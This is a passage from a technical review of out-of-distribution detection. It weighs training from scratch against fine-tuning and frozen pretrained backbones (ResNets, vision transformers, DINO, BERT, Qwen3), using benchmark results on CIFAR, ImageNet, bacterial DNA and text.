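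In all these figures, even the methods "without outliers" can be tuned with a few examples of what to reject. Zhang and colleagues let methods tune their settings on 1,000 images from 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet categories, and RankOOD also uses validation data to weight the parts of its score.

### Control, size and inherited biases

Training from scratch has practical advantages that don't depend on winning benchmarks, and one is control over the data. A developer who trains only on CIFAR-100 can establish that the network has never received a picture labelled airplane, and can check the training set for unlabelled airplanes in the background. At one second per picture, checking all 50,000 images would take 14 hours, while checking DINOv3's pretraining images would take more than 53 years. In a safety test of how a system reacts to something new, these checks help the developer determine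 which objects were absent from its training data.

Control over the data also limits inherited biases. A pretrained backbone reflects whatever its training data over-represented or left out, and users can rarely check what that was. Tack and colleagues make a related argument that outliers can differ from the training data in countless ways, so any particular set of outside examples may bias the detector towards the kinds it includes. A small dataset has biases too, but they are easier to find, and the developer can correct them by collecting different pictures.

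Small models take less computing to train and run. The ResNet-18 in these experiments has about an eighth as many weights as a mid-sized vision transformer. Denipitiyage and colleagues report about 14 seconds of computing per epoch for CIFAR-100, so their full 500 epochs take around two hours, and a researcher can try a different training objective in an afternoon. This advantage is weaker when a suitable pretrained network is freely available, since its user doesn't have to do the pretraining, but a large network still needs more computing to process each picture.

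Finally, a suitable pretrained network may not exist. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) points out that ImageNet consists of ordinary colour photographs, while some detectors work on depth images or three-dimensional medical scans, to which ImageNet features transfer poorly. He and colleagues suggest that in such fields, the effort of building a large general collection may be better spent gathering and labelling more target data.

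## The case for fine-tuning a large pretrained network

A pretrained network may detect out-of-distribution inputs better than one trained from scratch, even if it classifies no better. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) tested this in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, their reply to He and colleagues.

### The 2019 experiments

The comparison used Wide ResNets, which are residual networks with more channels per layer. The baseline networks started from random weights and trained on the target dataset for 100 epochs. The pretrained networks first trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k photographs shrunk to the target image size, then were fine-tuned for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or 20 on Tiny ImageNet. Fine-tuning updated all the weights at a low learning rate. Both groups used maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the out-of-distribution score.

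Pretraining raised average AUROC across eight OOD test sets from 91.5% to 94.5% for CIFAR-10, from 69.4% to 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and from 71.8% to 73.9% for Tiny ImageNet. The table shows where those gains came from. Each cell gives the AUROC (%) for training from scratch, followed by the AUROC with pretraining.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 → 96.7 | 48.8 → 96.5 | 49.4 → 67.4 |
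| Two-valued noise | 97.5 → 97.6 | 52.3 → 98.8 | 70.7 → 75.0 |
| Synthetic blobs | 94.7 → 97.2 | 85.9 → 89.6 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| Textures | 88.3 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 79.7 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| House numbers | 91.8 → 95.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 | 86.6 → 89.1 |
| Places365 (scenery) | 87.4 → 91.0 | 74.1 → 74.6 | 76.8 → 74.6 |
| LSUN (scenery) | 88.7 → 93.7 | 70.5 → 70.9 | 73.2 → 71.6 |
| Other objects | 87.1 → 90.7 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 71.7 |

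(The "other objects" are CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 classifier, and ImageNet-21k categories outside ImageNet-1k for Tiny ImageNet.)

The CIFAR-100 classifier's large gain comes mostly from the two noise test sets. The networks trained from scratch were at chance on both, and pretraining fixed that. Without those two sets, the average rises only from 75.7% to 78.3%, and the score on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD test, doesn't rise at all. The CIFAR-10 classifier's results are better evidence for pretraining, because it gained three to five points on almost every set of real photographs.

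Tiny ImageNet gained least, and all of its average gain comes from Gaussian noise. It was also the only target dataset whose classes Hendrycks and colleagues removed from the pretraining data, which they had to do because its 200 classes all come from ImageNet. These results could mean that pretraining helps detection only when the pretraining data covers the target classes, but they don't establish it.

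One such case can't establish that, because the Tiny ImageNet experiment differs from the CIFAR experiments in several other ways. Its images are larger, it has more classes, its networks were fine-tuned for twice as long, and removing 200 classes left a fifth fewer for pretraining. Isolating the cause would require fine-tuning two backbones on the same dataset, one pretrained with the related classes and one without. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, leaving out 153 related ImageNet classes, and accuracy on adversarial images fell by only about one percentage point. They report no such comparison for OOD detection.

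### Vision transformers and the 96% result

The near-OOD gain missing from the 2019 CIFAR-100 results appeared in 2021 with vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and repeatedly updates every vector using information from the others. Fort and colleagues took transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned all their weights on CIFAR-100. They left out the usual random crops and flips because these made the features worse.

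With the class-wise Mahalanobis score, a standard transformer separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 95.5%. A hybrid that first processes the image with ResNet layers reached 96.2%, more than ten points above the from-scratch record. Even MSP gave 92%. On easier tests, the hybrid reached 97.8% for house numbers and 99.0% for textures.

A detector with an AUROC of 96% still makes a fair number of mistakes. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the hybrid rejected 19% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, or 38% with MSP. Some of the mistakes come from flaws in the benchmark. The CIFAR-10 pictures that the detector scored as most in-distribution included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer, and both animals are CIFAR-100 categories. CIFAR-10's automobiles also include vans, which are labelled as buses in CIFAR-100.

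How much of this result is due to pretraining? Fort and colleagues ran the same test with other backbones, all pretrained and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. These included BiT (Big Transfer), a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer, a patch-based network without the transformer's attention mechanism.

| Backbone | Test accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 |
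| BiT ResNet-101, triple width | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
| Hybrid transformer | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| Vision transformer, stopped early | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| DINO transformer (no labels) | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

All the backbones except DINO had learned from the labels of ImageNet-21k. If that pretraining were sufficient, they should have scored about the same, but the ResNet-50 came 14.5 points below the hybrid. It also fell short of OpenHybrid, which used no outside data. Ren and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from scratch and got 80.1% with MSP and 81.0% with the relative Mahalanobis score, so on this pairing a pretrained ResNet-50 can look barely better than a network with no pretraining. (With the class-wise Mahalanobis score, the network trained from scratch managed only 74.9%.)

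Classification accuracy doesn't explain the differences either. The large BiT network was slightly more accurate than the standard transformer, but its Mahalanobis AUROC was five points lower. Attention can't be essential, since MLP-Mixer doesn't use it. Something else about these architectures or their pretraining must account for part of the 96%.

Fort and colleagues included DINO, which was pretrained without labels, to show the effect of labels. It was less accurate after fine-tuning than the ordinary transformer, so they stopped fine-tuning the ordinary one early, at about the same accuracy. The transformer pretrained with labels was still 4.3 points better at detection, which they attribute to supervision. But the two networks may also have been pretrained on different data. Fort and colleagues describe DINO as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whereas its developers, Caron, Touvron and colleagues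 (2021), say in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that they used "the ImageNet dataset" and compare their results with others on the 1,000-category version. If they also trained on that version, DINO had less than a tenth as many pretraining pictures as the ordinary transformer.

The table has no transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, so it doesn't show how well the architecture would do without pretraining. It probably wouldn't do very well, since transformers need more training data than convolutional networks, as Caron and colleagues note. Pretraining and architecture most likely work together: pretraining makes it possible to use an architecture that can't be trained properly on 50,000 images alone, and this architecture gains more from pretraining than a ResNet does.

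### Tests with the same architecture

Later work on ImageNet keeps the architecture fixed. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) evaluates 222 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The test data were NINCO, which contains hand-checked photographs of objects outside ImageNet-1k, and synthetic images such as noise.

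Pretraining on the larger collection clearly helped. With the Mahalanobis score, the best ImageNet-21k models had an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO, while no model trained only on ImageNet-1k got down to about 40%, whichever score was used. Müller and Hein also scored the ImageNet-21k networks before fine-tuning, and every one improved afterwards. The best went from roughly 40% to about 30%. This is stronger evidence for pretraining than the CIFAR results, though the labelled dataset here is large, with over a million pictures.

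The benefit depends on details that a developer could easily overlook. Most of the ImageNet-21k models fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01 rejected nearly all the synthetic images, but at 0.03 every model accepted at least 30% of them under the Mahalanobis score. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures was a poor predictor of these failures. Some of the most accurate models in the study could detect difficult photographs of unfamiliar objects but failed on noise. A large pretraining collection is also not always enough. Transformers pretrained as part of CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k commonly had an FPR95 above 90% with the Mahalanobis score, and did better with scores based on logits.

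Most of NINCO's categories also occur in ImageNet-21k, so exposure during pretraining could inflate the results of models pretrained on it. However, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that these models were the best detectors both for categories that occur in ImageNet-21k and for those that don't, although one of the two groups had only nine categories.

On a harder test, even networks with very large pretraining collections do poorly. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet-1k's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 categories. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original annotators had labelled as an electric ray. All eight supervised models in the study accepted most of these pictures, even with the best detection score for each model. A ResNet-50, the only one trained on ImageNet-1k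 alone, did worst, with an FPR95 of 80.2%. The best, at 64.4%, was a linear layer on a frozen DINOv3 backbone. The models also differ in size and architecture, so the gap between them can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

### Why fine-tuned features might work better

Fort and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes a classifier less dependent on shortcuts, which are features that predict the training labels well enough but have little to do with the object itself, such as the sky behind a rocket. Sky is much less useful in a pretraining dataset with thousands of categories, because birds, kites and airliners also appear against it. The network therefore has to learn features such as wings, beaks and tails, and it already has them when fine-tuning starts.

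Two-dimensional plots of the features of sunflowers, turtles and automobiles illustrate the case for fine-tuning. A small ResNet trained from scratch produces overlapping clusters and gives the automobiles, which are OOD, a low Mahalanobis distance. A pretrained transformer separates the three groups but doesn't give the automobiles clearly higher distances until it is fine-tuned. This is only one example with three categories, and the two networks differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining.

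The analysis by Ren and colleagues is more informative, because it breaks the Mahalanobis distance into separate directions of feature space:

$$(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c) = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is the input's distance from the class mean along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. In a Wide ResNet trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 images were unusually far from the mean in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but looked much like CIFAR-100 images in the rest. The sum includes every direction, so the many uninformative ones can hide the difference that the informative ones show.

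Fine-tuning appears to remove this problem. For a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, it raised the class-wise Mahalanobis AUROC from 67.2% to 94.4%. The relative version, which is designed to cancel the uninformative directions, rose from 79.9% to 93.1%. It was far better than the ordinary version before fine-tuning but slightly worse afterwards, as one would expect if little was left to cancel. This explanation, which Ren and colleagues present as a conjecture, supports the idea that fine-tuning tightens the classes, but neither they nor Fort and colleagues measured how much the networks relied on shortcuts.

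Tighter classes matter because the Mahalanobis score divides by the variance of the training features. If fine-tuning cuts the standard deviation of those features in some direction to a third of its original value, and an airplane's features stay where they are, that direction adds nine times as much to the airplane's squared distance.

### Learning from a few known outliers

Well-separated features also make it easier to learn from outliers. In what Fort and colleagues call few-shot outlier exposure, a developer has a handful of pictures from each OOD class and trains a new linear layer on top of the fine-tuned backbone. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the layer has 110 outputs, one for each of the $K = 100$ familiar classes and $O = 10$ outlier classes. The familiarity score is the total probability of the familiar ones:

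$$S(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p(c \mid x)$$

With one picture per outlier class, training has 50,000 familiar pictures and ten outliers. To balance them, the method repeats each outlier by the factor

$$\Gamma = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}|}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}|} \cdot \frac{O}{K} = \frac{50{,}000}{10} \cdot \frac{10}{100} = 500,$$

which gives every class the equivalent of 500 pictures.

Ten outlier images raised the hybrid transformer's AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the same backbone reached 88.7% and 95.7%, respectively. This gap is a good argument for fine-tuning when outliers are scarce.

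These figures are not comparable with the 96% result because the ten training outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers. The detector sees one example of an airplane, for instance, before it has to reject airplanes. Ordinary outlier exposure uses different classes for training and testing. The few-shot version suits a team that wants to filter out a kind of unwanted input it keeps finding, but it doesn't measure how the detector would handle a class missing from the training outliers.

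Fort and colleagues also gave CLIP only the names of the outlier classes, with no images and no fine-tuning. The score was again the share of probability that CLIP assigned to the familiar names. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, adding the ten outlier names raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. For house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. This method takes very little effort, but the developer has to be able to say in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

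### The genomics result

Fort and colleagues also tested the approach on bacterial DNA to show that it extends beyond photographs. They used a benchmark from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Its familiar inputs are sequences of 250 DNA letters from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. Sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 provide OOD examples for choosing settings, and another sixty discovered after 2016 provide the OOD test set. The problem is realistic because an estimated 60% to 80% of sequences in real samples come from unknown bacteria.

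The earlier classifier, a small convolutional network, reached an AUROC of about 66% with MSP. Fort and colleagues replaced it with a six-layer transformer. They pretrained it like the language model BERT, hiding 15% of the letters in each sequence and training it to fill them in, and then fine-tuned it to classify the ten familiar classes. With the Mahalanobis score, the transformer reached an AUROC of 77.5%.

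The "pretrained" network in this experiment was pretrained only on the benchmark's own training sequences, without their labels, and its unlabelled validation sequences. That makes it a from-scratch method in the sense used for CIFAR-100, much like contrastive training on the target images. The validation set also contains bacteria from OOD classes, though not the OOD classes in the test set. The result therefore supports self-supervised training on the target data, but the experiment does not test whether a large general network would help. Even the benefit of self-supervised training is uncertain, because the experiment also changed the architecture and did not include a transformer without pretraining for comparison.

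The size of the improvement is also open to question. The 66% was the best result for MSP, not for the benchmark. In 2019, Ren and colleagues had already reached 75.5% by training two models to predict each DNA letter from the letters before it. One learned from the real sequences, and the other from sequences with random mutations, which destroy the meaningful patterns but keep much of the general composition. The score is the difference between their log-probabilities:

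$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The subtraction cancels features that many bacteria share, such as the proportion of the letters G and C, which had caused errors when the first model was used alone (62.6%). The transformer's gain over this method is two points rather than eleven.

The result also depends on when training stops. Fort and colleagues used the validation outliers to choose the best version of the network for each score. Ren and colleagues (2021) report the same peak Mahalanobis AUROC of 77.5%, which the network reached early in fine-tuning, when it classified only 84% of test sequences correctly. By the end of training, the AUROC had fallen to 55.9%. The relative Mahalanobis score and MSP both finished at 72.0%, which is a more realistic expectation for someone without sample outliers to help decide when to stop.

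### Language

In language, the gap between pretrained networks and older ones is wider. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews, then used MSP to score text from five other sources, including newsgroup posts, picture captions and news translations. Average AUROC ranged from 49% to 73% for seven older models and from 83% to 89% for four fine-tuned transformers. On newsgroup posts, a model that only counts words scored 17%, meaning it usually assigned higher confidence to posts on topics such as motorcycles or computer hardware than to film reviews.

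The transformers were also more accurate on film reviews, but accuracy alone is a poor explanation for their better detection, since the most accurate of the older models, at 87.5%, was also the worst detector. Model size made little difference, with the large version of BERT scoring 88.4% and the base version 88.1%.

Six of the seven older models had used some pretraining too, in the form of ready-made vectors for individual words. GloVe, a common set of these vectors, was trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT, so more text can't be the reason for BERT's advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the text or the self-supervised training task may partly explain it. BERT's pretraining also covers the whole network, which learns how words combine, while the older models had to learn that from the film reviews.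 The experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining the whole network from that of the change in architecture, and its outliers are not especially close to film reviews.

The familiar and unfamiliar inputs are closer together in CLINC, because both are requests that users might make of the same assistant. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CLINC's known intents and reached 97.9% with the Mahalanobis score and 97.0% with MSP. They did not test a model trained from scratch, but BERT already reached 92.0% before fine-tuning when they used the relative Mahalanobis score. Barkley and colleagues have since found that frozen language networks can detect OOD inputs without any labels.

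Not all later findings favour pretraining. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found that pretrained transformers had less robust representations than older models when part of the dataset was noisy. Their study covers robustness in general, not out-of-distribution detection, but real text datasets are often noisy, and the 2020 film-review benchmark was clean.

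*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) examines how much fine-tuning adds to what a language network has already learned. It tests classifiers that distinguish AI-written from human-written text on output from AI models that were absent from their training data. This measures whether a familiar distinction carries over to new sources, not whether a classifier can detect an unfamiliar class. A linear layer on frozen features scored 0.752 and the fine-tuned network scored 0.831, where chance is 0.5. About three quarters of the fine-tuned network's advantage over chance was therefore available before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning still did better on four of the five architectures when both methods used the same data.

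## The case for using a pretrained network without fine-tuning

A developer can also leave the pretrained weights unchanged and compare the features of each new input with those of familiar inputs. Some methods of scoring this comparison don't require category labels.

One practical advantage is that a single frozen backbone can serve several purposes. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, describes an object detector that set a record on COCO using a frozen backbone and an added network of 100 million weights. An OOD score could use the same features with little extra computation.

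The scientific claim is that general pretraining already separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, so fine-tuning adds little. Ren and colleagues' 2021 results seem to contradict this, because their transformer detected unfamiliar inputs poorly with the class-wise Mahalanobis score until they fine-tuned it. But the poor detection could also mean that the backbones of the time were too weak.

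### One backbone for many datasets

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, compared a frozen backbone with CSI and SSD, contrastive detectors that learn new features for every familiar dataset, which can take 1,000 epochs or more. Xiao and colleagues downloaded a single ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet with a later version of SimCLR, and used it for every dataset. They clustered the features of the familiar images without labels, then scored each new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

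Earlier work had already used nearest-neighbour distances between ImageNet features, and *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that this approach outperformed all previous self-supervised methods. Xiao and colleagues added a broad comparison, including one between backbones pretrained with and without labels. The table gives AUROC (%) with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset.

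| OOD test set | CSI, trained on CIFAR-10 | Frozen, pretrained without labels | Frozen, pretrained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 99.8 | 98.3 | 86.3 |
| LSUN (scenery) | 90.3 | 92.9 | 69.9 |
| ImageNet | 93.3 | 91.8 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.2 | 81.7 | 70.4 |

(The LSUN and ImageNet rows use corrected versions of these test sets, without artefacts from faulty resizing.)

The frozen backbone pretrained without labels came close to CSI or beat it on three of the four sets. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, it was 7.5 points worse than CSI, and SSD scored higher than both at 90.6%. The backbone had also been pretrained on the same collection used for the ImageNet result.

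In other tests, one category was familiar and the rest of the dataset was OOD. On CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad categories, the frozen backbone scored 92.6% and CSI 89.6%. On CIFAR-10, the backbone was slightly worse, with 93.8% against 94.3%. It may do better in these tests than with all of CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as OOD, because a single category forms a compact group in the feature space. Ten categories cover much more of that space, and unfamiliar objects can easily fall among them.

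Pretraining with labels gave much worse results throughout than pretraining without them. With dog photographs as the familiar data and a separate pet collection as OOD, the backbone pretrained with labels scored 72.4% and the one pretrained without them scored 94.5%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a classifier mainly keeps information about its own labels, which may be of little use for other data. However, Fort and colleagues found that pretraining with labels was better for transformers after fine-tuning.

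Results with a frozen backbone also depend on how the developer resizes the images and which network they choose. CIFAR images have to be enlarged about sevenfold for an ImageNet network. On the grouped CIFAR-100 test, enlarging them by repeating pixels gave 80.7%, while a smoother method gave 92.6%. Using a wider ResNet-50, with 4,096 features instead of 2,048, lowered the score from 92.6% to 87.2%. Each familiar category had only 2,500 images, too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions.

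### Two detectors that use no labels

Five years later, Barkley and colleagues tested the claim on much stronger backbones. They evaluated 59 pairings of a frozen backbone with a task, 51 for images and eight for text. The image backbones were three generations of DINO and a supervised vision transformer. The text backbones were BERT and three sizes of Qwen3, a recent large language model.

One of the two detectors was the label-free Mahalanobis distance, which summarises all the familiar features with a single mean and covariance. The other, ReSCOPED, uses the density of the features immediately around an input.

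An input can have high density and still be atypical. In a standard normal distribution with $d$ dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. With 768 features, that distance is about 28, so an input exactly at the centre would have the highest density but be unlike nearly every training example.

ReSCOPED takes this into account by comparing the slope of the log-density with its curvature. If $z$ is a feature vector and $p$ the density of the familiar features, the slope and the resulting ratio are:

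$$s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z), \qquad T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z s(z)\big)}$$

Statisticians call $s$ the score function, which gives the "score-curvature ratio" its name; it isn't a familiarity score. The numerator is the squared steepness of the log-density at $z$, and the denominator adds up how sharply the log-density bends downwards in each direction. The numerator and denominator have the same average over familiar inputs.

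For a standard normal distribution, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2 / d$. This ratio is about 1 for a typical input, 0 at the centre, and about 4 for a point twice as far out as usual. Real features are not normally distributed, so their typical ratio may not be 1. ReSCOPED therefore records the ratios of the familiar training inputs and treats a new input as OOD if its ratio is rare among them, whether too low or too high.

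The true density is unknown, so ReSCOPED estimates its slope with a small diffusion model of about 8 million weights, which learns to remove noise from the frozen features. Training this model takes two minutes on one graphics processor. "Without fine-tuning" therefore means that the backbone stays fixed, and only the Mahalanobis detector avoids training altogether. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level by testing how well ReSCOPED separated house numbers from celebrity faces, then used the same level for every other task. Detection was close to its best over a wide range of noise levels, so this choice probably made little difference.

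### Results with larger image backbones

The table shows AUROC (%) for three sizes of DINOv3, with the Mahalanobis result first and ReSCOPED second. ImageNet-200 consists of 200 ImageNet-1k categories.

| Familiar and OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 92.3 / 91.9 | 97.0 / 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 99.7 / 99.4 | 99.0 / 96.8 | 98.3 / 96.9 |
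| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | 71.4 / 61.7 | 79.5 / 82.9 | 86.5 / 85.5 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 70.0 / 61.2 | 80.0 / 83.8 | 90.8 / 91.0 |

Near-OOD detection improves greatly with model size. With the Mahalanobis score, the large model gains about 11 points over the small one on CIFAR-100 and 21 on NINCO, but loses 1.4 points on house numbers.

The features seem to matter far more than the detector. An earlier, pixel-based version of ReSCOPED scored 47.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly worse than chance. The same kind of ratio reached 96.9% on features from the large DINOv3 model.

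The two detectors' results also converge as the backbone grows, with their average difference on the ImageNet-200 tests falling from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less with larger backbones. With Qwen3, the difference also shrank on one of their two text benchmarks, from 17.5 points for the smallest model to 0.2 for the largest. However, they compared only two detectors, and the evidence for convergence comes from only two model families. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that no single method performed consistently across differently pretrained models. Newer backbones aren't always better either. At the base size, using the Mahalanobis score, DINOv2 did better than DINOv3 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (95.2% to 92.3%) but worse on house numbers (82.9% to 99.0%).

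On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED with the large DINOv3 model reached 94.3%, about two points below the 96% Fort and colleagues got with fine-tuning. A frozen backbone used without labels can therefore come close to the best fine-tuned results of 2021. But DINOv3 is newer than Fort and colleagues' model and was pretrained on far more images. Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune it, so their results don't show how well a fine-tuned DINOv3 would do.

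### The same backbone before and after fine-tuning

Müller and Hein compared older backbones before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. The comparison covers 27 base-sized vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, out of 296 in their study. They scored the networks with the class-wise Mahalanobis distance, which needs labels to compute the class means even when the network is frozen.

On NINCO, fine-tuning improved all 27 networks at both learning rates, 0.01 and 0.03. At the lower rate, it reduced the worst frozen network's FPR95 from 86.8% to 37.6% and the best's by nine points. The best network's AUROC rose only from 92.4% to 94.3%. A good frozen backbone was thus already a fairly good detector, and fine-tuning helped most where the pretrained features suited the score badly.

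How well the fine-tuned networks rejected the synthetic images depended heavily on the learning rate. At 0.01, 19 of the 27 networks accepted 1% or less of these images, but at 0.03 all 27 failed. Before fine-tuning, all 27 had also done badly, accepting between 46% and almost 100%.

The frozen networks were already failing on these images. Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate, 0.03, made only four of the 27 worse. The others improved, though not enough to be useful. These results therefore don't show that a high learning rate generally destroys good pretrained features.

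For one frozen network, the AUROC on synthetic images was only 17%, which means that noise usually scored as more familiar than real photographs. The Mahalanobis score may be partly responsible, because it can't reject an input for being too close to a mean. ReSCOPED can in principle, but Barkley and colleagues did not test it on synthetic images. The simplest images in their tests were photographs of house numbers.

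Pretraining settings also affected whether fine-tuning worked. Fourteen of the 27 networks had been pretrained with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, all 14 accepted 1% or less of the synthetic images, while eight of the 13 with weaker weight decay still accepted more than 18%. Müller and Hein suggest that strong weight decay gives the features a helpful structure, which gentle fine-tuning preserves. This can't fully explain the result, because the 14 networks also did badly on synthetic images before fine-tuning.

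When Müller and Hein instead used the largest logit of the fine-tuned networks as the score, the detectors rejected nearly all synthetic images at both learning rates. But on NINCO, they accepted between 43% and 62% of the OOD images, compared with 29% to 52% for the Mahalanobis score.

The kind of pretraining matters too. Mahalanobis distance worked poorly on the pool's 74 transformers that were pretrained with CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. With logit-based scores, they were at most slightly better at detection than networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone. CLIP matches images to captions by cosine similarity, which depends on a feature vector's direction but not its length, and Müller and Hein think this produces features that don't suit current distance scores. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave the best detectors overall, though the dataset has far fewer images than CLIP's training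 set.

### A closer comparison with DINOv2

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the before-and-after comparison with a base-sized DINOv2 model, a modern self-supervised backbone. They used ImageNet-1k as the familiar data and computed the nearest-neighbour score both times. The table gives FPR95 (%), where lower is better.

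| OOD test set | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Places (scenery) | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| SUN (scenery) | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| Textures | 35.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 29.3 | 28.3 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse on three of the four sets, but the improvement on textures was large enough to improve the average. Average AUROC, however, fell slightly, from 92.7% to 92.2%. Overall, detection was about as good with fine-tuning as without it, although fine-tuning raised classification accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0%. With MSP, the fine-tuned model was clearly worse at detection, and its FPR95 rose from 40.9% to 48.1%.

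The test data are a weakness of this experiment. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that many of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k contain a substantial share of objects from its classes, which is why they made NINCO. Zhao and colleagues tested the frozen model on NINCO and another difficult set, ImageNet-O, and report an average FPR95 of 8.9%, but they give no such figure for the fine-tuned model. It is hard to see why the frozen model would do so much better on these sets than on sets that are usually easier.

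They also showed that a more specialised kind of fine-tuning can improve DINOv2 considerably. Their method replaces the last block of the transformer with several copies, called experts. Each expert learns to handle one group of similar categories, and a small added layer, the router, selects the expert for each picture. This limits how much training on one group disturbs the features of another. The method also trains on blends of two pictures, and blends them less strongly for categories the model already recognises well.

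The experts alone reduced the average FPR95 from 29.3% to 22.6%, the blended pictures alone reduced it to 23.9%, and the two together reduced it to 17.0%. So the frozen DINOv2 features had room for improvement, even though ordinary fine-tuning barely helped. A developer who has labels and is willing to design the training around detection can still improve detection a lot.

### Frozen language models and changes of subject

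The language results of Barkley and colleagues are more mixed than their image results. They used the intent benchmark CLINC150, named for its 150 known intents, and SST, in which the familiar texts are film reviews and the OOD texts come from other sources.

On CLINC150, the label-free Mahalanobis score rose from 79.1% with BERT to 85.6%, 86.7% and 90.3% with the three sizes of Qwen3, the largest of which has about 4 billion weights. On SST, BERT scored 96.5%, while the best Qwen3 model, again the largest, scored 95.1%. A fine-tuned BERT scored higher than both, at 98.1%, but it had also learned to distinguish the reviews from an auxiliary dataset of other text, which is closer to outlier exposure than to ordinary fine-tuning.

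*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and found that how well frozen features work on a language task depends on what makes the text unfamiliar. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data and sentence pairs from a reasoning benchmark as OOD, the frozen model made almost no mistakes, with an FPR95 of 0%, against 24.8% for the best fine-tuned version. When both familiar and OOD texts were film reviews, but from different collections, the frozen model's Mahalanobis AUROC was 99.6%, against 89.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

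The result reversed on a single collection of news articles split by topic, with some of the topics treated as unfamiliar. With the Mahalanobis score, the frozen model reached 55.0%, barely better than chance, while the fine-tuned model reached 87.7%. With the nearest-neighbour score, the frozen model reached 81.6% and the fine-tuned model 92.5%.

The geometry of the features helps explain this. In the frozen model, all newsgroup posts lie in one tight cluster, and the average angle between the means of different classes is only 1.5 degrees. Text from another source falls outside the cluster and is easy to detect, but a new topic from the same source falls inside it. Fine-tuning pushes the classes apart, to an average angle of about 91 degrees for newsgroups. New topics can then fall in the gaps between classes, but so can text from other sources, which ends up closer to the familiar classes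 than before.

The newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in several of the OOD sets, so some of the near-perfect results may come from detecting differences in length. The film reviews and news topics are therefore probably a better guide to how the two approaches differ.

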